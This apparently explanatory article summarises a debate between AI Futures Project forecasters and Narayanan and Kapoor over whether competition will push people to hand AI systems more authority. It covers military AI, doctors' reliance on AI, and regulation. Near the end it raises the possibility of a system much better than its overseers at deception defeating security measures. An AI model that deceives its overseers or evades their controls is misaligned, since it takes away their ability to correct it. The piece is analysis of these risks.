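The forecasters expect competition to push people into giving AI systems more authority. Alexander argues in the AI Futures Project post that the most aggressive users of AI, rather than the most cautious, will determine how fast it spreads. He notes that the US Defense Department signed $800 million in contracts with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in the summer of 2025, more than a year earlier than in the forecasters' scenario.

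Narayanan and Kapoor reply that races to cut corners on safety are common in the history of industry, and that regulation has often ended them. Their example is self-driving cars, where Waymo was cautious and became the leader, while Cruise deployed its cars more aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind. They also doubt that countries will race each other to neglect safety, because most of the accidents would happen at home.

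But as they acknowledge, this works best when people can easily see what caused the harm. The cause of a car crash is usually easy to identify, but researchers still argue about what social media has done to its users, and regulators have been slow to act. If AI gains influence mainly by advising officials and executives, its effects may be even harder to trace than those of social media.

Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis, saying that it involves secret capabilities and needs deeper study. Alexander credits them with honesty about this, but thinks a discussion of arms races cannot leave out the military. The exclusion weakens their case, because a country that waits for a safety review during a war risks defeat, which is a stronger reason not to wait than a company's risk of losing customers. The military also depends on AI from civilian companies, so Alexander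 expects military competition to discourage governments from controlling those companies.

The two sides also disagree about how much people already rely on AI for important decisions. Alexander cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in making clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. A doctor who asks for advice keeps the power to decide, but if the advice is nearly always right, a sensible doctor will nearly always follow it, and the AI may end up making most of the decisions even though no one chose to let it.

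Both sides agree in their joint Asterisk essay that today's AI systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decision-making. The forecasters add in a footnote that handing over important decisions might make sense later, once developers have rigorously shown that the systems are safe enough. The two sides disagree about whether companies, governments and armies will withhold such control from AI when a rival might not, and whether ordinary security measures would still work against a system much better than its overseers at planning and deception.

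Narayanan and Kapoor admit that regulation would be harder if AI spread too fast for regulators to act in time. In April 2025 they had seen no examples of rapid adoption in high-stakes work, and they called the rate of adoption "a key metric to track". Records of which decisions organisations let AI make without human approval would be more informative, since what is officially counted as human oversight can be either careful review or automatic approval.
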